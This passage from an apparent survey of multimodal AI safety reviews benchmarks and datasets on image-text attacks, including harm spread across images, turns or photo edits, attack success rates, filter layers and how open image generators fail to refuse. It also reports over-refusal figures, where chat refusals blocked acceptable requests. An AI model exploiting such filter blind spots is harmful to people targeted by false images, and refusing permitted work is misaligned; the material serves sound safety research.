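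3. The smaller GPT-4o-mini answered the question without the picture. GPT-4o judged that question and answer, and the team discarded any text it found unsafe.
4. People selected and edited the remaining cases.

This process produced 1,019 questions from 2,000 pictures, because GPT-4o often refused to write one. The text-only check for harmful content removed just 55, and human reviewers then rejected almost nine in ten of the remaining 964, leaving 102. It was evidently much easier to avoid obviously harmful text than to produce a pair that was clear, difficult and harmful only in combination.

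Ordinary filters rate most of the finished inputs as safe. The filter on Microsoft's GPT-4V service classified 94.76% of them as safe, and Gemini's found negligible harm in 95.96%. Each of the 167 human-made cases has a safe and an unsafe reference answer. Two independent researchers reviewed these cases and disagreed with the intended labels on 1.8% of them.

GPT-4V gave safe answers to about 53% of the human-made cases, the best result among the 15 models in the 2024 study. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the study's method of judging answers for both safety and effectiveness is still useful. For the user on the rooftop, a bare refusal is safe but does little good, while a caring reply that discourages self-harm is both safe and effective. Many joint cases involve a user who is at risk or hasn't noticed a danger, so the best training target may be a warning instead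 of a refusal.

#### How well models combine the parts

VLSU measures the joint case alongside many others. A model proposed things to photograph, the researchers retrieved real pictures of them, and a model wrote text for each picture with a chosen level of harm. Three annotators usually labelled each text and each image-text pair, and one of the researchers labelled each image. Besides safe and unsafe, the labels included borderline, for content that touches on a harmful subject without malicious intent and that a model should answer with care.

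The image, the text and the pair each get one of three labels, which gives $3^3=27$ possible combinations. Ten never occurred, partly because unsafe text always made the pair unsafe. A benchmark of 8,187 pairs covers the other 17.

The study covers seventeen models and reports over 90% accuracy on clearly unsafe content, but only 20% to 55% when the model had to read image and text together to find the harm. These figures measure how accurately models label image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe, not how often attacks succeed. A model might refuse a request it would mislabel, or help with one it would label correctly.

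The range from 20% to 55% also comes from comparing only five models. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same range in a preprint of *VLSU* with eleven models, before they added GPT-5, o3 and the Claude 4.5 models. The range should not be taken as a result for those newer systems.

There are also few joint cases. The researchers report 126 comparisons between pairs of annotators for S-S-U prompts, and three annotators make three comparisons per prompt, so there were probably only about 40 such prompts. With so few, the margin of error on one model's accuracy is up to about 15 points either way. The drop from above 90% is still too large to be explained by sampling error.

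Ambiguous labels don't seem to be the main cause of the drop. Annotators agreed with each other 82.5% of the time on S-S-U prompts, compared with 64.5% when a safe image came with unsafe text. The third label, "borderline", may matter more, because a model that gave a joint case this label had detected a problem but was still scored as wrong.

In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had correctly labelled both the image and the text when it judged them separately. Better image recognition alone would probably not fix these errors. In the other 66%, the model misjudged at least one of the two parts. These figures cover every kind of mistake in the benchmark, including harmless pairs that the model called unsafe, so the share of successful attacks that happen this way may differ from 34%.

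Prompting models to consider the image and text together helped only some of them. Palaskar and colleagues told the models to describe the image, summarise the text and its intent, assess the two together and then choose a label. GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45.8 to 54.4. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 42.3 to 51.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. Human annotators scored 91.0.

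Instructions about how to behave had a larger effect, but mostly changed how cautious the model was. Replacing an instruction to be harmless with one to be helpful lowered Gemini 1.5's refusal rate from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline prompts, but also from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe ones. With the same change, Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused fewer unsafe prompts and more safe ones.

### Intent spread over several images or turns

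A user can also split a request into more than two parts, such as several images in one prompt or messages spread over a long conversation. Checking each part separately turns up only harmless content, and checking each image together with its caption still misses a connection between the first image and the fifth.

The strict version of the joint case extends to $n$ pieces, where the whole is unsafe but every smaller selection is safe. For one image and one text, an annotator has to make three judgments, on the image, the text and the pair. With $n$ pieces there are $2^n-1$ selections to judge, so a request in five pieces would need 31 judgments. Real datasets can use looser definitions, but the amount of labeling work helps explain why most safety examples consist of one request and one answer. The MIS training set covers only part of this pattern, requests with several images.

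In a conversation, the developer must also decide when the model should stop helping. At the beginning there may be no good reason to refuse. A training example therefore needs harmless answers to the early messages and a safe answer when the harmful purpose becomes clear. If the developer marks the early messages as harmful too, the model learns to refuse ordinary questions.

Developers test for intent that emerges over a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes tests on self-harm and violence that use conversations where typically no single message reveals the user's intent. GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on all of these tests. OpenAI also tests the model together with a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations, which addresses a weakness of checks that examine one message at a time.

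Another OpenAI test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Even if each attempt had only an independent 2% chance of working, the model would pass a 50-attempt test with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI's description of these tests doesn't mention images, so the results give only indirect evidence about intent spread across images.

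### Results for newer models

The final version of *VLSU* includes several models newer than those that produced the 20% to 55% range. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, at labeling each pair as either safe or unsafe. MSTS consists of joint cases, and VLSBench combines harmful images with safe text. The last column covers all the combinations in VLSU, with borderline pairs counted as safe.

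| Model | MSTS | VLSBench | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 42.4 | 81.6 |
| o3 | 78.0 | 39.8 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | 33.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.5 | 47.9 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 | 56.9 | 78.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 99.5 | 72.5 | 40.8 |

The scores on MSTS are much higher than the earlier range for joint cases suggests. Newer models are only part of the reason, since GPT-4o, an older model, scored 93.3%. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that the researchers counted every MSTS and VLSBench pair as unsafe, so a model could get 100% on both by always answering "unsafe". GLM-4.1V-9B seems to have answered "unsafe" almost every time. It had the highest scores in the table on MSTS and VLSBench, but only 40.8% on VLSU, where always answering "unsafe" would give 33%.

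GPT-5 is more convincing evidence of progress because it scored well on both MSTS and the mixed set. But it labelled fewer than half of the VLSBench pairs as unsafe, and every model in the table did worse on VLSBench than on MSTS. The four open models that Xiao and colleagues tested on HoliSafe also did worst on harmful images with neutral questions. Strict judging of innocent questions may partly explain this result too.

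*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026), an outside evaluation, found that all the models it tested did well on standard benchmarks but became substantially less safe under adversarial testing. GPT-5.2 had the most consistent results overall. Safety declined on text prompts as well as prompts with images, so the decline reflects a general weakness against determined attackers and not only a gap in mixed-modal training.

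OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model released in September 2026, on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and measured how often its responses were safe. It generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't separate requests in which the text or image is harmful by itself from those that are harmful only in combination, so the improvement could come mostly from the first kind.

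## Requests to edit and combine images

Users can also combine images and text to request a picture. They might upload a photograph and ask for a change, supply two photographs to merge, or refine an image over several messages. Text-to-image safety data don't cover these requests well, even though the output is also a picture. Those data train a model to judge descriptions, and an edit request doesn't describe the finished picture.

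Someone who wants an image generator to draw a harmful scene from scratch has to describe the scene, at least indirectly, but an edit request describes only a change. For example, "Write 'Tom' on the lid" is fine if the uploaded photo shows Tom's lunch box, but if the box is Priya's, the edited photo is false evidence about whose lunch it is. The same instruction can produce a harmless picture from one image and a harmful picture from another, and a model that judges only the words has to treat both requests alike.

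*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tests editing systems by pairing 330 safe and 330 unsafe images with the same nine general edit instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. A system that considered only the text would refuse equally often for safe and unsafe images. Because the unsafe images are clearly harmful by themselves, the benchmark tests whether a system takes the uploaded image into account. It doesn't test the harder case in which the image and the instruction are harmful only in combination.

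Combining images can create a meaning that none of the inputs has alone. A photo of Tom, a photo of Priya's half-eaten lunch and the instruction "Seat him at this table" are all harmless, but the result appears to show Tom eating Priya's lunch. A user could also build the same picture in steps, asking for an office kitchen, then a man who looks like Tom, then a lunch box, and finally Priya's name on the lid. Such a series doesn't look suspicious in itself, since OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* advertises refining images through conversation as a feature.

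### The same harmful picture, requested in four ways

UniSAFE, a benchmark released by Lee and colleagues in March 2026, compares these kinds of request directly. It contains 6,802 cases across seven task types. For each case, the researchers started with the smallest element that would make a request break the rules and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a harmful target around it. When the target was a picture, the model then worked out inputs that could produce it: a full description, a harmless picture with an edit instruction, two harmless pictures with an instruction, or a four-message sequence. Two experts reviewed every set of inputs, and a third settled disagreements.

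Each of the 781 harmful pictures appears in four versions. The three tasks with text answers share a separate set of 1,226 targets. The table lists attack success rates in percent for two commercial systems and two open models, averaged over three judge models.

| Request | Output | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 | UniWorld-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed description | Image | 26.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
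| Edit one image | Image | 29.0 | 51.6 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Combine two images | Image | 34.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Four-step editing | Image | 31.3 | 53.9 | 17.4 | 36.0 |
| Typed request | Text | 6.2 | 36.4 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| Request written in an image | Text | 5.5 | 26.5 | 32.8 | 47.2 |
| Image with a question | Text | 12.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 43.3 |

GPT-5 did worst when it had to combine images. With 781 cases per task, the 8.4-point difference between typed descriptions and combinations is too large to be chance, but the 2.6-point difference between typed descriptions and single edits could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 failed most often on four-step editing, and about equally often on combinations and typed descriptions.

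The edit and combination requests add a picture to the prompt, but they also hide the harmful element that a typed description names, so the extra failures could come from either change. The cleanest test of image input alone is among the text-output tasks, where the researchers rendered the typed requests as images of the same words on a white background. None of the four models in the table failed more often on the image version. Typographic prompts are evidently not a special weakness of every model, although the open models' lower failure rates could be due to trouble reading text in images.

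The largest difference for GPT-5 is between text and image output. Attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time when a typed request called for text and 26.4% when it called for a picture. Neither kind of request includes an image, so image input can't explain the 20-point gap. The gap appeared whether the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 points) or GPT-5 nano (16 points).

However, the text and image tasks don't all cover the same harms, which may explain part of the gap. The text tasks include cybersecurity, privacy and scams, which the image tasks leave out, while legal rights such as copyright appear only in the image tasks. The gap for Gemini 2.5 was only 7.6 points, and it compares two different models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the pictures.

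Companies also have looser rules for some pictures than the benchmark does. Lee and colleagues found that a category of violent images had one of the highest failure rates. OpenAI generally allows depictions of violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers ChatGPT's image generator at that time. Some of GPT-5's measured failures may therefore be pictures that OpenAI meant to allow. This problem affects the comparison among the four image tasks less because they share the same targets.

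### Open models that fail to edit

All eight open models that could edit images had lower attack success rates on editing requests than on typed descriptions. Qwen-Image's rate, for example, was 73.1% on typed descriptions and 57.4% on editing, and UniLiP's was 60.5% and 36.2%. On average, open models also had lower rates than the two commercial systems on combining images (27.6% against 39.2%) and on four-step editing (37.4% against 42.6%).

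This would be an impressive safety record if the open models were refusing the requests, but Lee and colleagues found no sign that any of them did. The published scores, which run from 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless output up to 3, allow a rough check. If $A$ is the attack success rate, $h$ the share of outputs with a score of 3 and $r$ the share of refusals, the average score is

$$R = 1 + A + h - r.$$

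Since $h$ lies between 0 and $A$, the refusal rate $r$ lies between $1+A-R$ and $1+2A-R$. In four-step editing, GPT-5's average score was 0.97, so it or its filters refused at least 34% of requests. OmniGen2's average was 1.29, so it refused at most 6%, even though its attack success rate was much lower than GPT-5's.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often misunderstand complicated instructions and produce arbitrary images, which tend to be harmless. Consistent with this, OmniGen2's rate falls as the editing gets more complicated, and open models produced a smaller share of very harmful pictures than commercial systems when combining images or editing in steps.

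The paper's statistics on ability add little support. The paper reports a correlation of 0.53 between attack success on image tasks and scores on GenEval, a test of text-to-image skill. But the accompanying table lists only four models, and its image-task rates give a correlation of about −0.3. GenEval also doesn't measure editing.

A better test would give each model harmless edits of similar difficulty and count how many it completes. If OmniGen2 completed only 20% of harmless four-step sequences, an attack success rate of 17.4% would mean it completed nearly all the harmful sequences it was able to. If it completed 90%, weak skill could not explain the low attack success rate.

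Where a model's poor image editing limits misuse, that protection will probably fade as editing improves. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, preserves people's likeness much better than its predecessor and allows more detailed editing. Someone would need those abilities to make a convincing false picture of a real person.

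### Harm that the finished picture doesn't show

Judging the finished picture instead of the request can also miss harm. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the request makes. Its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 malicious requests in seven task types, including 390 typed descriptions of images and 229 edits. Four of the other task types consist of questions about pictures, and the last consists of requests for text alone.

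A judge model rates each response for contextual safety, based on the response and a summary of what the user wanted, and for intrinsic safety, based on the response alone. For instance, advice to open a panel and disconnect the red wire is harmless by itself but dangerous if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment. A graphic picture of an injury can break the rules even if the request was innocent. The benchmark counts a response as safe only if it passes both tests.

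The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe by each measure. The main judge was a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the researchers repeated the ratings with the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

| Model | Request | Contextual, small judge | Contextual, large judge | Intrinsic, small judge | Intrinsic, large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | Typed description | 20.7 | 39.9 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
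| Bagel | Edit | 50.2 | 61.3 | 26.7 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Typed description | 19.1 | 43.2 | 26.6 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Edit | 45.4 | 49.8 | 20.3 | 28.6 |

For edits, both judges found more unsafe responses when they knew the user's purpose, by 21 to 25 points for both models. A filter that checked only the edited pictures would be unlikely to catch those cases, however well it recognised harmful images.

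Human ratings show the same pattern. The small judge agreed with people on 93.0% of edits when it was given the purpose of the edit and on 79.9% when it was given only the picture. The human annotators also agreed with each other less when they saw the edited pictures without context. Peng and colleagues explain that many harmful edits are small and local. For example, a request to make someone look injured may leave only a slight mark.

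How much less safe editing is than generating an image from text depends on the judge. Gemini's contextual failure rate was 26 points higher for edits with the small judge but less than 7 points higher with the large one, mostly because the large judge was much stricter about images generated from text. For Bagel, an open unified model, the difference stayed above 20 points with both judges. Peng and colleagues call editing the weakest of the seven tasks, a conclusion that seems better supported for Bagel than for Gemini.

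The instructions in UniSAFE's edit requests are harmless on their own, while at least some in Uni-SafeBench state the harm outright, such as one about a man smashing glass and taking a necklace. A system could catch those by checking the text alone. Gemini's high failure rate therefore can't be entirely due to difficulty in combining the meaning of a picture and a text, because for some edits the words gave it enough information to recognize the harm and it made the picture anyway.

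### Why open image generators don't refuse

The open unified models refused none of the requests in the text-to-image part of Uni-SafeBench. Between about two thirds and three quarters of their responses still counted as safe, because the pictures did not contain the requested harm.

Peng and colleagues attribute the missing refusals to the separation between language and image generation. A chatbot refuses in writing, so it must be able to output text instead of what the user requested. Many open unified models can't do this once a user selects image generation. Janus-Pro, in the configuration that Lee and colleagues tested, always generates exactly 576 image tokens, which a decoder turns into a picture, so it can't return a written refusal. Other models pass internal states to a diffusion model, which produces a picture even if the language model would have refused the same request in a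 chat.

BLIP3-o shows that this problem can exist even when a model has kept all its earlier training. Its developers froze the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained a separate diffusion model to generate images from its internal states. In UniSAFE, BLIP3-o's attack success rate on typed requests for text was 47.7%, close to Qwen2.5-VL's 48.7%. On typed requests for images, the rate was 61.6%, and there were no refusals. The image generator had no way to write a refusal, whatever safety behaviour the frozen model had.

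Developers can overcome this obstacle. Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to write either a refusal or an affirmative reply before generating an image, which gives the model a chance to decline. Developers can also train a model to respond without words by drawing a harmless version of the requested picture. But both solutions need safety training designed for image requests, because adding more refusals to the chat data would do little for a system that skips the chat step.

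Peng and colleagues also found that unified models refuse less in ordinary text conversations, much as earlier work found for vision-language models. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with two unified models built on it, using 630 harmful text-only prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability of each possible first word of the response.

| Model | Probability of a refusal word | Probability of the likeliest word | Entropy | Contextually unsafe answers |
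|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.097 | 1.9% |
| Tar-7B | 0.173 | 0.857 | 0.537 | 25.7% |
| Bagel | 0.00002 | 0.287 | 2.880 | 46.3% |

Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible word. It is low when one word is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always begins with a word associated with refusal, while Bagel almost never does, and its first word is much less predictable. Because the prompts contain no pictures, the change can't come from difficulty in understanding images.

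The first word is only a rough guide to the rest of the answer, though. The judge labelled just 27.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as explicit refusals, far below 94.2%, perhaps because some of the same words also begin other harmless answers. More than half of Bagel's answers were not unsafe in context, even though refusal words had almost no chance of coming first. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model usually begins its replies.

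The test also doesn't show that combining understanding and generation inevitably weakens refusals, because the loss varied a lot between models with the same starting point. Show-o2, which also builds on Qwen2.5-7B, gave unsafe text answers 9.7% of the time, far less often than Bagel. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to current training practice rather than a single cause, and note that unified models generally receive no further safety training after the two abilities are joined. Much of the loss might therefore be avoidable.

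### Filters around commercial image generators

Commercial products rely on safeguards outside the image generator rather than on the generator's own refusals. In March 2025, OpenAI described three layers of protection for image generation in GPT-4o. The chat model can decline to start the image generator. If it starts the generator, classifiers check the text and any uploaded images and can block the request. Further classifiers and a model that reasons about OpenAI's policies then check the generated image before the user receives it.

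OpenAI tested the system with and without refusals by the chat model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the output broke the rules and the percentage of acceptable requests that the system refused.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
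| Generated automatically | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the prompts from human testers, chat refusals reduced unsafe output by 1.6 points and increased over-refusal by 8.5. On the automatic prompts, they reduced unsafe output even less and increased over-refusal by a similar amount. The chat model evidently refused many borderline but acceptable requests, while the filters already caught most of the harmful ones. On realistic scenarios, chat refusals increased over-refusal only slightly, presumably because most of those requests were far from borderline.

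These figures don't show how well the layers handle edits, because the realistic scenarios were text prompts and OpenAI combined the results for automated conversations with and without uploaded images.

A check on the picture alone can block harmless edits. At launch, OpenAI didn't allow any edits to uploaded photorealistic images of children, whatever the instruction. It used a classifier to identify these images and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, but 20% of the pictures it gave that label were mislabelled. Users would be unable to edit those pictures at all. If pictures of children were rarer among real uploads than in the test set, a larger share of these labels would be wrong.

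By April 2026, OpenAI was publishing more detail about how its layers overlap. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers 3,112 pictures generated from prompts meant to break the rules. Graders found 685 of them harmful. The image check would have caught 598 of the harmful pictures and the prompt check 529. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27.

The image check missed 12.7% of the harmful pictures and the prompt check 22.8%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about

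$$0.127 \times 0.228 \approx 2.9\%,$$

and the actual figure was 3.9%. So the two checks mostly missed different pictures, and using both was worthwhile. The result is an average over all prompts, however. For edits with a harmless instruction and a subtle result, both checks could easily fail together.

The same product has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it generates a picture. OpenAI trained the model in this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture rather than follow it literally. Before filtering, 6.7% of thinking-mode pictures were harmful, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the filters missed 12.5% of the harmful pictures in thinking mode and 3.9% in the standard mode, so about 0.8% of thinking-mode pictures and 0.9% of standard ones were still harmful after filtering. The training seems to have removed many of the harmful pictures that the filters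 would have caught anyway.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a new safeguard that analyses input images and prompts together to identify potentially malicious edits. In principle, the system could then accept a new name on Tom's lunch box and reject the same change to Priya's, provided the picture gives enough context.

OpenAI's tests don't yet show how much the joint check helps. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, let through harmful pictures for 1.09% of adversarial prompts, versus 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI also made other changes to the model and its filters, and it reports no separate result for edits. Its *Deployment safety* page has since listed a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

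Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 card reports an over-refusal rate, so it is unclear whether the newer filters block more or fewer harmless requests than the 2025 system. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. Some users, including a developer in the forum thread *API Issue*, still complain about excessive blocking, but complaints can't show how common it is.

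*SafeEditor* (2025) proposes repairing harmful pictures instead of blocking them. A unified model would make minimal changes to an image generator's output, so a user whose picture contains one harmful detail would receive a corrected version rather than an error. This approach suits pictures that are harmful by themselves. If the harm depends on who is in the uploaded photo or how the user plans to use the result, the model making the repairs would also need that context.

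## How mixed-modal refusal examples are collected

A mixed-modal refusal example consists of a picture, a text and a safe answer, and developers rarely start with all three. Some teams start with harmful text prompts and find pictures for them, others start with pictures and write the text, and others have models produce both. The starting point largely determines where the harm appears in the example, and therefore which attack patterns the model is trained on. The datasets described here all have written answers, so none directly covers requests to edit or combine pictures.

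### Converting text prompts

A company with a chatbot already has a collection of harmful text prompts. OpenAI turned part of its collection into training data for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes four steps:

1. GPT-4 picks the two most harmful short phrases in a text prompt.
2. A picture from the web replaces each phrase.
3. People review the results and remove poor ones, so that the meaning stays the same.
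4. The team adds varied system messages (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) to make the refusals more robust.

For example, "How do I steal Priya's lunch?" might become "How do I", followed by a picture of a hand reaching into a fridge and a picture of Priya's lunch box. The correct response is still a refusal. The original prompt is already known to be harmful, so nobody has to invent a new harmful request or judge whether the combination is harmful.

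In OpenAI's internal tests after this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The card doesn't give the refusal rate before training, the size of the dataset or an over-refusal rate, so it is hard to tell how much the converted prompts contributed. The only before-and-after figures measure refusal style. OpenAI wanted concise refusals, and the share that met this standard rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice.

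The test prompts may also have resembled the training prompts. For its tests on self-harm and graphic material, OpenAI replaced words in existing text prompts with up to two image synonyms. If it built the illicit-advice test the same way, the 97.2% refusal rate mostly measures how well GPT-4V refuses converted prompts, which are only one of the attack patterns.

Even for that one pattern, a developer can't list every variant. Suppose a prompt has two replaceable phrases and there are ten suitable pictures for each. Each phrase can then appear in eleven forms, as text or as one of the pictures. Leaving out the version that is all text, the number of mixed versions is

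$$(10+1)^2 - 1 = 120.$$

A third replaceable phrase raises the number of versions to 1,330, and the web has far more than ten pictures of most things. The training data can contain only a small sample of the possible versions, so the method works only if the model generalises from that sample.

Conversion also can't produce examples of harms that don't depend on a replaceable phrase. The request to make a label saying "Tom" for Priya's lunch box contains no harmful words to swap for a picture, so converting a typed refusal dataset would never produce it. The converted prompts look like picture puzzles, unlike what most people write to a chatbot. If pictures of knives appear only in prompts that the model should refuse, it may learn to refuse whenever it sees a knife. Harmless prompts with the same pictures would counter this, but the card doesn't mention any.

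OpenAI handled typographic prompts partly outside the model. A text-recognition tool extracts any words from an uploaded image, and a moderation system scores them much like typed text. The model and the surrounding refusal system together refused 100% of prompts shown as screenshots from a text refusal dataset. The text filter doesn't need training examples of every wording, but it can't catch image synonyms, which usually contain no words.

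### Starting from pictures

To build VLGuard, Zong and colleagues first took images from five existing research collections of private photographs, hateful memes, political memes, dangerous objects and bad advertisements. They then gave each image to GPT-4V with the same general prompt. If GPT-4V labeled the image harmful, it assigned a category, wrote one instruction about the image and explained why the image was harmful. If it labeled the image harmless, it wrote a safe instruction and a harmful one, with an answer to each.

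The training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones. That makes

$$977 + 2 \times 1{,}023 = 3{,}023$$

pairs, of which 2,000 are unsafe. Because every safe image appears with both a normal answer and a refusal, the model can't decide from the image alone whether to refuse. Harmful images have no such counterpart, since each one appears only in an unsafe pair.

This design leaves a simple rule that fits all the training data. In the notation introduced for text leakage, where $\ell$ is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the rule is

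$$\ell(m,q)=\max\{\ell(m,\varnothing),\,\ell(\varnothing,q)\}.$$

A model could follow the rule that a pair is unsafe exactly when the image or the text is unsafe by itself, without working out how the two relate. This rule gives the wrong answer for joint cases, where both parts are harmless but the pair isn't, and for acceptable questions about disturbing pictures, such as those a history student might ask.

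#### Preference data

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also starts from images but is about thirty times larger. The team searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, using six keywords for each of 53 narrow types of harm. A Gemini model wrote an easy question about each picture, and another turned it into a harder question and a harder statement. Gemini normally avoids writing harmful content, so the team had to jailbreak it for this step.

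Twelve models then answered each prompt. The team sorted the models into five groups by how safe their answers were and took two answers from different groups, so that the pair was more likely to differ clearly in safety. GPT-4V chose the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judge models can favour whichever answer comes first.

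The process produced 100,788 examples, 93,258 of them for training. The paper describes the construction as fully automated, but according to its appendix, people inspected all the images and removed explicit material. The team also dropped images with more than five words, because LAION-5B contains many slides and book pages. This filter keeps the focus on visual content but excludes typographic prompts longer than five words.

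A classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred answers in this dataset as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. A model can still learn from a pair of bad answers through preference training, but supervised training on the preferred answers would use some unsafe answers as targets.

BeaverTails-V, introduced in *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is a later preference dataset with more detailed labels. The researchers had GPT-4 suggest search terms for 20 types of harm, edited the terms by hand and collected images through the search engine Yandex. They searched harder for severe content, which would otherwise have been too rare, and people filtered the images over several rounds. A small vision-language model then wrote eight prompts for each image, partly using jailbreak strategies.

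The dataset has eight prompts per picture, so its roughly 32,000 prompts come from only about 4,000 pictures, while SPA-VL's training set has almost 32,000 pictures. Reusing pictures saves a lot of filtering, but the model sees less visual variety. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the dataset, listing about 30,000 training examples and 590 test examples.

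For each prompt, Ji and colleagues picked a random answer from the outputs of five models and paired it with the answer least similar to it. The models rarely wrote concise refusals, so the team took 4% of the responses from another model that did. Separate labels record which answer is more helpful and which is safer. On a seven-point safety scale, plain refusals score 0 or 1, and only responses that also warn or advise the user score 2 or 3. Developers can use this scale to train models to give warnings instead of blunt refusals.

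People often disagree about these labels. Ji and colleagues found that annotators focus on different parts of a picture and so interpret the same pair differently. The researchers added three severity levels to make the labels more consistent. Choosing between two answers is hard even without a picture. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the text-only dataset the name comes from, crowdworkers agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

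Ji and colleagues tested whether the images in such datasets matter by giving models the prompts with and without the images. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Text only | Text and image | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 18.8 |
| SPA-VL | Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.0 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| BeaverTails-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.9 | 56.5 | 21.6 |
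| BeaverTails-V | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.6 | 27.6 | 24.0 |

The paper concludes that images add little harm in earlier datasets and more in BeaverTails-V. The Qwen2-VL results support this, but the two increases on LLaVA are almost the same. An increase also doesn't prove that the picture supplied the harmful meaning, because a model may refuse less whenever a prompt includes any picture. Repeating the test with unrelated pictures would distinguish between these explanations.

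### Generating both parts

If models write the text and draw the pictures, a developer can decide in advance where the harm should be. The Multi-Image Safety dataset, or MIS, uses this approach for prompts with two pictures. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, describe the process:

1. Models extract harmful elements from the images and texts of existing safety datasets.
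2. A language model writes a harmful question involving two objects, replaces their names with references to the pictures and rewrites openly dangerous words in neutral terms.
3. An image generator draws the two objects. A vision-language model compares the pictures with the original question and improves the drawing instructions for a second round.
4. People and GPT-4o remove pairs that are harmless, meaningless or duplicated, and GPT-4o sorts the rest.

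Oddly, pairs whose text still showed dangerous intent after the last step went into the training set of about 4,000 examples. Pairs with neutral text went into the test set, which has 1,675 easy cases with visibly harmful pictures and 510 hard cases without them. One hard case combines a camera and a bedroom, which together suggest secret filming.

The training set therefore consists of prompts whose text was still harmful after rewriting, and all the joint cases are in the test set, which makes the test demanding. The training pictures can still be harmless by themselves, but a model could learn to refuse the training prompts from their text alone. Joint cases are also hard to produce on purpose. Only about one in twelve of the roughly 6,100 pairs the team kept had harmless text and harmless pictures.

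A large vision-language model writes the reasoned answers in MIS by describing the pictures, working out how they relate to the question and then responding safely. Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary questions to preserve the trained model's general ability to follow instructions.

HoliSafe, which is both a dataset and a benchmark, includes joint cases in its training set. Its developers collected about 6,700 images, almost two thirds from earlier datasets and the rest from image generators. GPT-4o then wrote the prompts and answers. For each safe image, it was supposed to write a harmless question, a harmful question, and a question that is harmless by itself but unsafe with that image. For each unsafe image, it wrote one harmless-sounding question and one harmful question, with a refusal for each.

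This produces five types of example. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) labels them SSS, SSU, SUU, USU and UUU, with one letter each for the image, the text and the pair, as in *VLSU*. The study uses HoliSafe to train a detector of unsafe prompts and tests it on joint cases from the hard part of MIS, among others. Testing on a dataset from a different source helps show whether the detector learned more than HoliSafe's style.

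HoliSafe's training set has 10,215 examples, of which 1,261 (12.3%) are joint cases. Each harmless pair should have one joint case, but there are 2,199 harmless pairs, so more than 40% of the expected joint cases are missing. Perhaps GPT-4o failed to produce a suitable question for many pictures, or the team rejected its attempts.

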